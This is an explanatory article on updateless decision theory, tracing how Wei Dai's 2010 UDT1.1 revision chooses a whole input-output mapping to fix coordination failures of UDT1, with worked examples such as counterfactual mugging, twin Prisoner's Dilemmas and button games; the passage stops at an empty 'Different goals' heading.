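# UDT1.1: Wei Dai's 2010 revision of updateless decision theory to choose a whole input-output mapping

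## What is updateless decision theory, and how did its first version choose?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of rules for choosing between options. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published the first of these rules in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Under an ordinary decision rule, an agent observes its situation, revises its probabilities and then takes the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). UDT skips the revision and ranks options by their expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything, even if the agent has since seen how things turned out.

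The 2009 rule is now called UDT1, or UDT 1.0. Dai replaced it with UDT1.1 in February 2010, after finding a case that UDT1 got wrong. The error is hard to see without knowing what UDT1 computes, and that computation looks perverse unless you know the kind of problem that motivated it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described one such problem on LessWrong in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. *UDT1.01*, an introduction from March 2024, uses a version with smaller sums. Omega, a reliable predictor who never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $10. On heads, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $10 on tails. Omega explains the arrangement and shows you that the coin landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

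| | Tails (probability 1/2) | Heads (probability 1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are someone who pays | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| You are someone who refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands tails, an agent that updates raises its probability for tails from 1/2 to 1. Paying now costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. The same agent would have signed a binding contract to pay if someone had offered it one before Omega examined it.

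In Nesov's version, you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you cannot commit to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. The sums are $100 and $10,000, which makes a disposition to pay worth $4,950 on average. Nesov granted that paying seems absurd in your position, and left it to readers to decide whether handing over the money counts as winning.

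The disagreement is over whether a gain in a branch that the agent knows did not happen should count for anything. Opponents of paying can point out that it leaves nobody in the actual world better off. Supporters can reply that agents who pay do better on average than agents who refuse, and that an agent who wants to have been the paying sort has to pay when the moment comes. One commenter under Nesov's post tried to settle the matter by inventing No-mega, an equally honest predictor who rewards people who would have *refused* Omega. Another commenter calculated that if you are going to meet one of the two, and either one's prize is ten times Omega's price, you should commit to paying Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%. The argument therefore doesn't justify paying everyone who claims to have tossed such a coin, because it depends on how much weight the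 prior gives to worlds in which a willingness to pay brings a reward.

### World programs

UDT1 pays, and it needs no special rule for Omega to do so. Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* because existing theories kept running into paradoxes and because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and LessWrong's founder, had not yet published the alternative he had promised, timeless decision theory. Dai set out to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

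He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code, S. The algorithm receives a string of bits, X, which holds all of its memories and sense data, and must return another string, Y, as its decision. The question is then what would follow if S, run on X, returned Y instead of some other string Z.

Dai begins with the consequences a choice has inside pure computation, which he calls its logical consequences. If a program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it will get Y back, and what it does next may depend on Y. The choice of Y can also affect a program that never calls S. If that program calls a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S for the same input, then choosing Y also fixes what S′ returns for X. A partial match between the two subroutines is enough. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of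 what S returns, or agree with S on only some inputs.

To get from computations to the physical world, UDT treats the universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. A program that represents a possible world is called a world program. The agent does not know which world program it lives in, so its designers give it a list of them, P1, P2, P3, ..., and preferences about how those programs should run. Counterfactual mugging requires two world programs, one in which the coin lands tails and Omega asks S for money, and one in which the coin lands heads and Omega consults its prediction of S.

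An agent with limited reasoning power can't directly determine how a world program would run if S returned Y. Dai therefore assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that somehow turns a supposed output into probabilities for how the programs would run. He acknowledged that this was a placeholder. He wrote that reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out was an unsolved problem, as was faithfully translating someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

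### The UDT1 rule

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note that strips out the motivation and keeps the formalism, writes the rule as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where

- X is the input that the agent has received, and Y is one of the outputs it could return;
- E is a list ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ containing one execution history for each world program, that is, a record of how the program runs;
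- M is the mathematical intuition, so that M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run exactly as E records if the algorithm returned Y on input X (for any fixed X and Y these probabilities add up to 1);
- U(E) is a number, the utility of having all the programs run in that way;
- Σ_E means that one adds up the products over every possible E.

The agent computes EU_X(Y) for each available Y and returns the Y with the highest total. McAllister adds in a footnote that the formalism does not specify how M works, including how much of the world programs' source code M can inspect.

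The prior in this formula is contained in the utility function U. Dai's post considers an agent whose preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another. He says a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each will represent those preferences, so U(E) becomes w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …, where the weights w are the prior. Because U does not take X as an argument, an observation can change what M estimates but not the weights.

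*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, takes the weights from the Solomonoff prior in the general case. Roughly, this prior gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can generate. But its author says in the comments that UDT can use any prior, and that toy problems use small, custom ones.

For the mugging, the tails program and the heads program each have weight 1/2, and the input X is "the coin landed tails". The first case is one where Omega's predictor is perfect. If S returns "pay", the agent ends $10 poorer in the tails program. In the heads program, the predictor computes that S returns "pay" on "tails", so the agent ends $100 richer. Counting a dollar as one unit, the expected utility is 1/2 × (−10) + 1/2 × 100 = 45. If S returns "refuse", both programs leave the agent where it started, so the expected utility is 0. UDT1 therefore returns "pay".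 It still takes as input that the coin landed tails, but it doesn't use that input to lower the heads program's weight.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Dai's version of the example, which uses Nesov's larger sums and swaps the faces of the coin, requires only that choosing to pay make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. Let a be the probability, according to M, that Omega predicts payment if S returns "pay", and b the probability that it predicts payment if S returns "refuse". With stakes of $10 and $100, the expected value in dollars is −5 + 50a for paying and 50b for refusing, so UDT1 pays whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.1. A predictor that is right 56% of the time, whichever way the agent decides, is good enough. At Nesov's stakes, a only has to exceed b by more than 0.01.

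Dai's second example shows that a UDT agent still takes evidence into account. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, determines the agent's payoff. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far. Its best output is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two. UDT1 gives the same probabilities as Bayesian updating here because the answer to "red, red" affects the score only in runs of the program where the first two balls are red. Every other run contributes the same amount whatever the agent answers, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. UDT1 and updating give different results only when the output on one input also makes a difference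 in worlds where the agent never receives that input, such as Omega's heads branch.

### Logical correlation

Omega's payment on heads depends on the agent's answer on tails because Omega's predictor and the agent run the same algorithm, or algorithms similar enough to give the same result. Discussions of UDT call this kind of dependence logical correlation. It is not causal, because no signal passes between the branches.

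*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, treats the other player's move as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is. But this calculation gives weight to outcomes in which the agents act differently, which is impossible for identical deterministic agents in the same situation. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each.

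UDT1 gets this right without modification. The world program calls S twice with the same input, so M puts all its probability on histories in which both calls return the same output. Cooperating therefore yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the opponent need not be an exact copy. If the opponent makes the same move as you 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

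Many decision theorists nevertheless hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational, because an agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. The two camps disagree about which facts an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting otherwise. Yudkowsky had reached a position close to Dai's by another route. He responded to Dai within days by posting *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His one-sentence summary there is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation, not just the movements of one body.

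The weak spot is M. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of what would logically follow if an algorithm returned something it does not return. Dai still listed this question as an open problem in September 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He also noted that UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which humans can't do. UDT had looked like a clear advance in its early days because it seemed to settle several old puzzles at once, but by 2023 Dai was no longer sure it was on the right track at all.

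### One output at a time

UDT1 picks a single output for the single input it has received. Readers often remember it differently. In the discussion under *UDT1.01*, one of them says that he thought UDT by definition worked out the best overall policy in advance, and the author has to explain that the 2009 post contains nothing of the kind. (A policy, or input-output mapping, assigns an output to every input the agent might receive.)

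The confusion is understandable, since Dai himself moved between the two ideas. In the urn example, he suggests that S could approximate the right predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and scoring each one as a whole, which is a search over mappings. In the comments, he considers an algorithm that works out what its creator would have written in a giant lookup table covering every possible input, then returns the entry for X. The rule in the body of the post uses neither a search over mappings nor a lookup table.

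The difference doesn't matter in the mugging or the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because the outcome depends only on what S returns for one input. It can matter in other problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he can infer from her silence that the card is high. She then loses $1 each time she draws a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she keeps quiet with both cards, Bob's best estimate is p = 1/2, and she loses 25 cents. Keeping quiet with a low card helps only if she would also keep quiet with a high one, because showing the high card would bring her average loss back to 50 cents.

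So an agent that holds the low card and follows UDT1 needs an estimate of what it would do with the high card, and only M can supply one. Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best mapping without further instruction, because M allows for logical correlations between the different instances of the agent. In February 2010 he reported a counterexample.

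## What was the bug in UDT1, and how does UDT1.1 fix it?

In Dai's counterexample, Omega tells you that there are now two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Most people see a way to win within seconds. The trouble starts when one tries to derive the winning choice from the UDT1 rule.

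### Why UDT1 fails

The copy with number 1 has to compare what would happen if S, the algorithm both copies run, returned A on input 1 with what would happen if it returned B. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gave S the same input, so their outputs had to be the same. Here the inputs differ, so S could return A on one and B on the other. The payoff depends on S(2), the output on the other copy's input. The mathematical intuition M therefore has to estimate what S(2) would be if S(1) were A, and Dai argued that neither possible answer is right.

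Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then make the same choice either way, and both get $0.

Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options seem to bring $10, so the copy with number 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the copy with number 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so neither gets the $10 it expected.

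In this second case, UDT1 fails because the two options tie. A simple tie-breaking rule such as "take the first option" sends both copies to A. A rule that depended on the number (odd numbers take the first option, even numbers the second) would win, but UDT1 contains no such rule, and adding one would cause failures elsewhere. For example, it would lose a version of the game suggested by one commenter, in which the payoffs are reversed so that the copies have to match. UDT1 with the simple rule wins that version on either supposition, because both options look equally good and both copies take A. So UDT1 can succeed when its copies need to make the same choice and either choice will do, but it has no way to assign them different roles.

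Another commenter asked whether the copies could randomize. They could, but if each tosses its own fair coin, their choices differ only half the time, so each gets $5 on average. A fixed plan that uses the numbers guarantees each copy $10.

Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory had the same bug, though he said he did not understand that theory well enough to be sure.

### The UDT1.1 procedure

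Dai's remedy was to optimize the whole strategy explicitly. On receiving an input X, a UDT1.1 agent does the following:

1. It sets X aside.
2. It goes through every input-output mapping that it could implement and works out how the world programs would run under each.
3. It picks the mapping S* whose consequences it likes best.
4. It returns S*(X), the output that this mapping assigns to X.

In McAllister's notation, the agent needs one thing that a UDT1 agent does not, a set I of mappings that it might, for all it knows, be implementing. For every mapping f in I it computes

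EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E and U mean the same as in the UDT1 formula. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest EU and returns f*(X).

UDT1.1 changes the arguments of M. UDT1 uses M(X, Y, E), which assumes that the algorithm returns Y on input X. This leaves open what the algorithm returns on every other input, so M has to estimate that too. UDT1.1 uses M(f, E), which assumes that the algorithm implements f and so fixes its output on every input. M may still have to estimate other things about the world programs, but not how the agent would behave on other inputs.

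X does not appear in the formula for EU(f). As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again and only has to look up each new input as it arrives.

In the discussion of McAllister's note, Vladimir Nesov objected that a single mapping can't represent a strategy in which the agent's output affects what it sees next. Dai replied that the input already includes the agent's entire memory, so the mapping has a separate entry for each history of earlier moves and observations. Nesov accepted that this works.

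With two inputs and two outputs, Dai's game has four mappings. McAllister counts the money of both copies, so a win is worth 20.

| Mapping | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets | EU(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 | 0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 | 0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 | 20 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 | 20 |

There is still a tie, this time between f3 and f4, but it does no harm. Neither copy has used its number yet, so both run the same computation, considering the same mappings in the same order and getting the same totals. If the program takes the first of the best mappings, both copies choose f3. Each copy then applies f3 to its own number, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

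Under UDT1.1, the copies need to break the tie between f3 and f4 in the same way so that they both follow the same mapping. They also broke their tie in the same way under UDT1, but that tie was between outputs, so they returned the same output and failed. The rule for breaking the tie between mappings can be arbitrary, but it must be deterministic and must not depend on the input. If each copy tossed its own coin, half the time they would choose different mappings and get nothing. For example, if copy 1 followed f3 and copy 2 followed f4, both would return A.

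The same method also solves the card game in which Alice can show her card to Bob. Of her four mappings, keeping quiet whichever card she holds has the lowest expected loss. A UDT1.1 agent holding the low card therefore keeps quiet, without predicting what it would have done with the high one.

### Green and red buttons

In Dai's game the two best mappings are equally good, but UDT1 can also go wrong when a single mapping is best. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows this with a simpler example. You ask an agent to press a green button or a red one. Then you erase its memory of the press, tell it that this is its second time, and ask it to press again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. You explain the payoffs beforehand, and the agent remembers the explanation.

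Pressing green twice is plainly best. Whether UDT1 does so depends on its prior. Demski and colleagues write the two rules as

UDT1: π*(o) = argmax_a E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

UDT1.1: π* = argmax_π E_p(u | π* = π)

Here o is the observation, a an action, π a policy and π* the policy the agent actually follows. E_p(u | ...) is the expected utility under the prior p, given whatever follows the bar, and "argmax" means the option that makes this quantity largest. The conditional expectation serves the same purpose as M in McAllister's version.

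Suppose an agent at its second press treats its other press as independent of this one. Let q be the probability, under its prior, that the other press is red. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better when q is above 2/3. With q = 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green $1.00. If the agent reasons the same way at both presses, it presses red twice and collects $5, half of the $10 it could have had by pressing green twice. This happens even though its belief about the other press was accurate and red was the better button given that belief.

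UDT1 can avoid this mistake if it treats its two presses as strongly enough correlated, and one could argue that it should, since the same algorithm produces both. Suppose that with probability c the other press is certain to match this one, and that otherwise it is red with probability 0.9 as before. UDT1 then presses red if c is below 7/17, or about 41%, and green if c is above that. But an agent that always expected its other instances to do as it does would get nothing in Dai's game, which requires the opposite correlation because the copies have to differ.

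UDT1.1 compares green-green at $10, red-red at $5 and the two mixed mappings at $0, and it picks green-green. Each mapping specifies both presses, so the comparison doesn't depend on how strong the correlation is or on the prior probability that the other press is red.

The example works only if the agent is told that this is its second time. Demski and colleagues note that if the two choices looked identical to the agent, UDT1 would press green every time, because a single output would determine both presses.

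*Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki article, describes a variant in which the second instance exists only in a simulation. You toss a coin, show the agent the result and offer it a choice between $10 and $20. You also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and you pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent treats the simulated choice as independent, the calculation is the same as for the buttons, with every sum doubled. UDT1 takes the $10 if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its counterpart doing the same, while UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

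### Is the answer obvious?

Several readers of Dai's post did not see the difficulty. One of them, Mitchell Porter, explained that he knew he and his copy had to choose differently. The pairing of A with 1 and B with 2 came to him unprompted, as part of the familiar numbering of the alphabet. He reasoned that it would probably come to his copy as well, so he chose A. Another commenter agreed that this pairing made more sense than the reverse.

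A third commenter pointed out that Porter was relying on two orderings that people already associate with each other. Omega could have called the options "blegg" and "rube", and might have given the other copy the list in the opposite order. The commenter proposed fixing this by sorting the players' labels and the options' labels alphabetically and giving the first player the first option.

Dai replied that these readers were missing the point. He wrote that there are obviously ways to make the right decision here, and that he had given one himself. He wanted to know whether an agent could get there by considering logical correlation alone, as he had assumed when he designed UDT1. He also complained that when someone posts a decision problem, people tend to explain how they would decide instead of asking what algorithm would solve that problem and all the others it might face.

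Some commenters doubted that this mattered. One could not see why anyone would want to rely on logical correlation alone rather than just make the right decisions. Another argued that ordinary expected utility maximization handles the game if the agent breaks ties as Porter did, and that an agent without this habit would try to acquire it if it expected such games. Someone replied that this amounted to a decision theory of deciding to use the best decision theory.

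Porter's account in fact supports Dai's fix. He found a mapping from numbers to letters that he and his copy could both be expected to find, then looked up his own number in it, rather than working out what his copy would do if he chose A. The alphabetical scheme works the same way. Both are informal versions of UDT1.1 that use familiarity or alphabetical order instead of the program's tie-breaking rule.

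### Could a better mathematical intuition rescue UDT1?

Nesov had a more technical objection: he thought Dai's use of "by symmetry" wasn't justified. S is deterministic and will return one particular letter on input 1, so the supposition that it returns the other letter is false, and a false supposition implies anything. So even if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, it doesn't follow that S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output has to assign probabilities to such statements, and these need not be symmetric.

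Dai answered that if the two cases differ, something in the algorithm must treat them differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. The reply was that "1" and "2" are different inputs. What an agent with limited resources proves about S can depend on details of the agent's design, so the asymmetry could be hidden inside M.

McAllister took this further by writing down an M with which UDT1 wins. The table shows what it predicts.

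| | If this copy returns A | If this copy returns B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Copy 2 returns B (utility 20) | Copy 2 returns B (utility 0) | A |
| Copy 2 | Copy 1 returns A (utility 0) | Copy 1 returns A (utility 20) | B |

Each copy treats the other's output as fixed, and each prediction is correct. McAllister argued that the predictions about the options not taken are reasonable too. If someone forced copy 1 to return B, copy 2 would still return B, as in the table. He concluded that some UDT1 agents succeed in Dai's game, so success there doesn't require UDT1.1.

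Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the winning outputs and chosen an M that led to them. The same method could be used to "prove" that, in any problem, some UDT1 agent makes the right choice and some UDT1 agent makes the worst one.

McAllister tried to meet the criticism with three conditions on M that do not mention which outputs win:

- M must be certain which history would follow from each output.
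- The agent must actually receive the utility that M leads it to expect.
- If someone forced one copy to return a different output and left everything else alone, the result must be what M predicted for that output.

He then worked through the cases and found that only two versions of M satisfy all three conditions. One leads copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, the other does the reverse, and the copies win in both cases.

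This is a better argument, but Nesov still saw no grounds for M to be certain of either of the two surviving versions, since nothing in the conditions favours one over the other. M is also supposed to be a general algorithm for estimating how programs will run, and its designer chooses the algorithm, not the results it gives in a particular game. McAllister replied that the agent's builder could pick between the two versions with an arbitrary tie-break, such as alphabetical order. But the builder would then be choosing the outputs of both copies together, before either has a number, which is policy selection done by the builder instead of the agent.

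McAllister's conditions can also hold when UDT1 does poorly, as the green and red buttons show. If M predicts at each press that the other press will be red whatever the agent does now, UDT1 presses red both times and gets the $5 it expected. Had someone forced one press to be green, the other would still have been red and the payoff would have been zero, again as predicted. This M satisfies all three conditions, but UDT1 earns only half of the money available. The conditions guarantee success in Dai's game only because every pair of outputs that satisfies them there happens to win. McAllister was not optimistic that they would work in general.

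Dai's argument shows that one can't rely on the UDT1 rule to produce the best mapping. It does not prove that every UDT1 agent must fail, since UDT1 leaves M unspecified and some choices of M win. UDT1.1 explicitly requires the agent to choose the best mapping. Dai called the fix straightforward only for agents that share the same source code and preferences. When he joined the exchange with McAllister, he asked whether the three conditions could be extended to games between players who want different things, and said he did not see how to do it.

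## Which coordination problems does the fix solve, and which does it leave?

An agent that might receive several inputs resembles a team whose members can't talk to one another. Imagine a separate player for each input, who chooses only the output for that input. The players all receive the same payoff, since they are the same agent with the same preferences. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. The green and red buttons make one with two players, one for each press:

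| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Pressing green twice is a Nash equilibrium, and so is pressing red twice, because a player who switches alone from red reduces the payoff from $5 to nothing. An agent that checks its outputs one at a time can therefore find no improvement on red and get only $5. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing all four entries and choosing the largest. The largest entry is always an equilibrium, because any switch that helped a player would lead to a larger entry.

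Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this in her 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Her agents see only their current observation and remember nothing earlier. She calls a policy locally optimal if, at each observation, it takes only actions with the highest expected utility given the rest of the policy. An agent that can't tell which of several situations it is in weights each by the number of times it expects to be there. Every policy with the highest expected utility overall is locally optimal, because otherwise making a better action slightly more likely at some observation would raise the total. But a policy can be locally optimal without being the best, just as a team can be stuck in a poor equilibrium.

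### When every instance gets the same input

A comment under *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) gives an example with only one observation. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If his policy is always to leave, he can be sure that any exit he comes to is the first. Driving on would bring him to the second, where he would leave and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. If he instead drives on with probability c at each exit, the expected value is 1 − c + 2c². This falls as c rises from 0 and doesn't get back to 1 until c = 1/2, so small changes to his policy lower the expected value.

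UDT1 avoids this problem without the fix. Both exits give the algorithm the same input, so supposing that it returns "drive on" determines what happens at both, and UDT1 compares 2 with 1. When there is only one input, as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing a mapping is the same as choosing an output.

### When several inputs don't matter

An agent with several possible inputs doesn't always need the fix. Soares and Fallenstein recommend policy selection because an agent choosing a policy can always choose the one that conditions on its observations, while an agent that conditions on its observations can't always imitate the best policy. They credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the idea in 1994 and mention related proposals from 2004 and 2010 by other philosophers.

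In one blackmail example, a researcher who can predict an agent's behaviour threatens to crash the stock market with a computer virus. The crash would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the agent can prevent it by paying $100 million. The researcher plants the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that takes the virus as given pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But the researcher doesn't target agents who would refuse, so an agent that compares policies refuses.

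But UDT1 refuses too. If it returns "refuse" on the input "the virus is in place", the researcher predicts this and never plants the virus. The example shows the advantage of not updating, which UDT1 already had. Soares later wrote that not updating accounts for much of the benefit that he and others had credited to policy selection.

Policy selection is also not enough by itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant in which the researcher bases his prediction on a copy of the agent's original source code. An agent that compares policies only by what they cause still pays, because nothing it does now can cause the old copy to behave differently. The agent also needs to take logical correlation into account.

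### The footnote in *Functional Decision Theory*

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented a theory close to UDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best consequences. Their main equation is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P holds the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is the observation and V is the value of the outcome. The "do" sets one variable, the function's output on x, and recalculates everything that depends on it. A different observation means setting a different variable. As in UDT1, the agent changes its output on one input at a time.

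In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they preferred a version that chooses among policies. They left it out because it makes a difference only in certain multi-agent dilemmas, none of which they discuss.

Their treatment of the transparent Newcomb problem shows why they didn't need it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if it expects the agent, on seeing the box full, to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent sees that the box is full. Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes if it saw the first one empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind is worth 990,000 + 10q dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth 10,010 + 990q. Leaving it behind is better by at least $979,000 whatever q is, so the agent doesn't need to know what it would do on the other input.

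Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, called the published theory a downgrade from UDT1.1 and said the footnote was wrong. Soares replied, through a colleague, that he knew of no case that needed the fix and didn't involve several agents coordinating. Slepnev answered with three versions of what he considered a single problem:

- Coordination: two people wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each presses button A or button B, and both get $100 if they press different buttons.
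- Amnesia: one person wakes up in a red room one day and a blue room the next, remembering nothing in between. The prize is $100 for pressing different buttons on the two days.
- Prediction: one person wakes up in a red or a blue room and presses a button. A predictor works out which button this person would have pressed in a room of the other colour and pays $100 if it is the other button.

"A in the red room, B in the blue room" wins all three, but only the coordination version has two people in it.

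Another commenter gave a numerical example. An agent learns the value of O, which is 0 or 1, and then takes either action 0 or action 1. A predictor who knows the agent's source code but not O estimates p0, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O is 0, and p1, the probability that it does so if O is 1. The agent's utility depends only on these two predictions:

utility = p0 − 100(p0 − p1)²

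Utility rises with p0 but falls steeply as the gap between p0 and p1 grows. Suppose the agent has learned that O is 0 and treats p1 as fixed at 0. It then maximizes p0 − 100p0², which peaks at p0 = 0.005 with a utility of 0.0025. The mapping that takes action 1 in both cases makes p0 and p1 equal to 1 and gives a utility of 1, which is 400 times as much. If the agent can't randomize, it chooses action 0 and gets a utility of 0, because action 1 would give −99 with p1 fixed at 0.

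Soares said he had not thought of framing such problems in terms of predictors, and agreed that it was incorrect to say policy selection "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas". He kept the weaker claim that it matters only in problems that can be turned into multi-agent problems where the agents must coordinate before they make their observations in order to win.

Any problem with several inputs becomes a multi-agent problem if each input counts as a player, so the substance of Soares's claim is the need to coordinate. Slepnev's rooms require coordination because the right button in the red room depends on which button the agent would press in the blue one. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't require this coordination, since an agent that sees a full box should leave the $1,000 behind whatever it would do on seeing an empty one.

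The published equation continued to cause confusion. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a later LessWrong post, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its clone, with one randomly made a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role before choosing. The last column of the table averages the two payoffs to give the agent's expected payoff before it knows its role.

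| Inmate | Guard | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent following the published equation changes its output for "guard" while holding its output for "inmate" fixed, or the reverse. Defecting is then better in either role, and the clones end up with −1 and 0. Although both outputs come from the same underlying computation, the "do" operation cuts a variable off from whatever normally determines it, so changing one output doesn't affect the other. UDT1.1 compares the averages and cooperates in both roles. A commenter pointed out the footnote, and the post's author agreed that an FDT that chooses policies would solve the problem.

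Once the clones have their roles, they want different things. But they can still use the averages, because each judges the mappings from a prior under which it was equally likely to be the guard or the inmate.

### Selecting an equilibrium or reaching one

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), Slepnev argued that a UDT agent doesn't have to assume that the other players also use UDT. If all the players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT gives them the highest expected utility available, so nobody has a reason to depart from it and it is a Nash equilibrium. A reader objected that this only justifies assuming that the others use UDT, and that if they have already settled on something else, carrying out your part of the best plan may be a mistake. Slepnev accepted this and said he was very unsure about the idea.

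Abram Demski thought the argument was closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1, because players who decide separately can end up in a poor equilibrium. His example was the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to go after a hare, both do. Demski saw UDT1.1 as a way to select a good equilibrium. Slepnev disagreed and offered two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons.

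In one game, Alice and Bob both get $100 if they both press button 1, $200 if they both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, but Slepnev said UDT1 can solve it because Alice and Bob have the same input. In the other game, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the buttons may differ. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. This game has only one equilibrium, but Slepnev said UDT1 can't reach it.

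Demski asked why UDT1 wouldn't obey the instruction, since obeying seems better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. He and Slepnev had different versions of UDT1 in mind. Slepnev's version looks for proofs of statements such as "if every instance told to press button 1 does so, the utility is 500". It can't easily prove this one, because the payoff also depends on what an instance told to press button 2 would do. UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "press whichever button you are told to" brings $500. On this view, the fix makes more equilibria reachable but plays no part in choosing among them.

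If UDT1 uses probabilities instead of proofs, the $500 game is easy. Obeying brings at least $100 and disobeying brings at most $100, so obeying is never worse, whatever the agent believes about the other player. The red and green buttons remain hard, and they fit Demski's description better, because UDT1 can reach the red equilibrium and stay there. Demski also doubted that UDT1 would always solve the $100 and $200 game, since that depends on whether it believes the two choices are correlated. Slepnev conceded that the distinction might blur once a mathematical intuition replaced proofs, and said that nobody could know until someone formalized it.

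### Same goal, different programs

Copies of one program automatically choose the same mapping, even when two mappings tie. In the discussion of Dai's two-copies problem, McAllister asked what would happen if the players had different source code and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Both players would see that "♠ takes A, ♣ takes B" and the reverse are equally good. But if they represent the symbols differently and list them in different orders, they might break the tie differently and get nothing.

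Other commenters suggested conventions. One proposed alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades, and another proposed the order of suits in bridge, which puts spades first. Someone found 4,090 web pages that listed the suits from spades down to clubs and 2,950 that listed them in reverse. A convention helps only if the other player is likely to think of the same one, and UDT1.1 does not provide that knowledge. McAllister thought the problem would disappear if the players could read each other's source code.

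Reading the code doesn't settle how similar two programs have to be to cooperate. The LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes this as an unsolved problem for FDT because, without an account of when two agents are similar enough, the theory cooperates reliably only with exact copies of itself.

### Different goals

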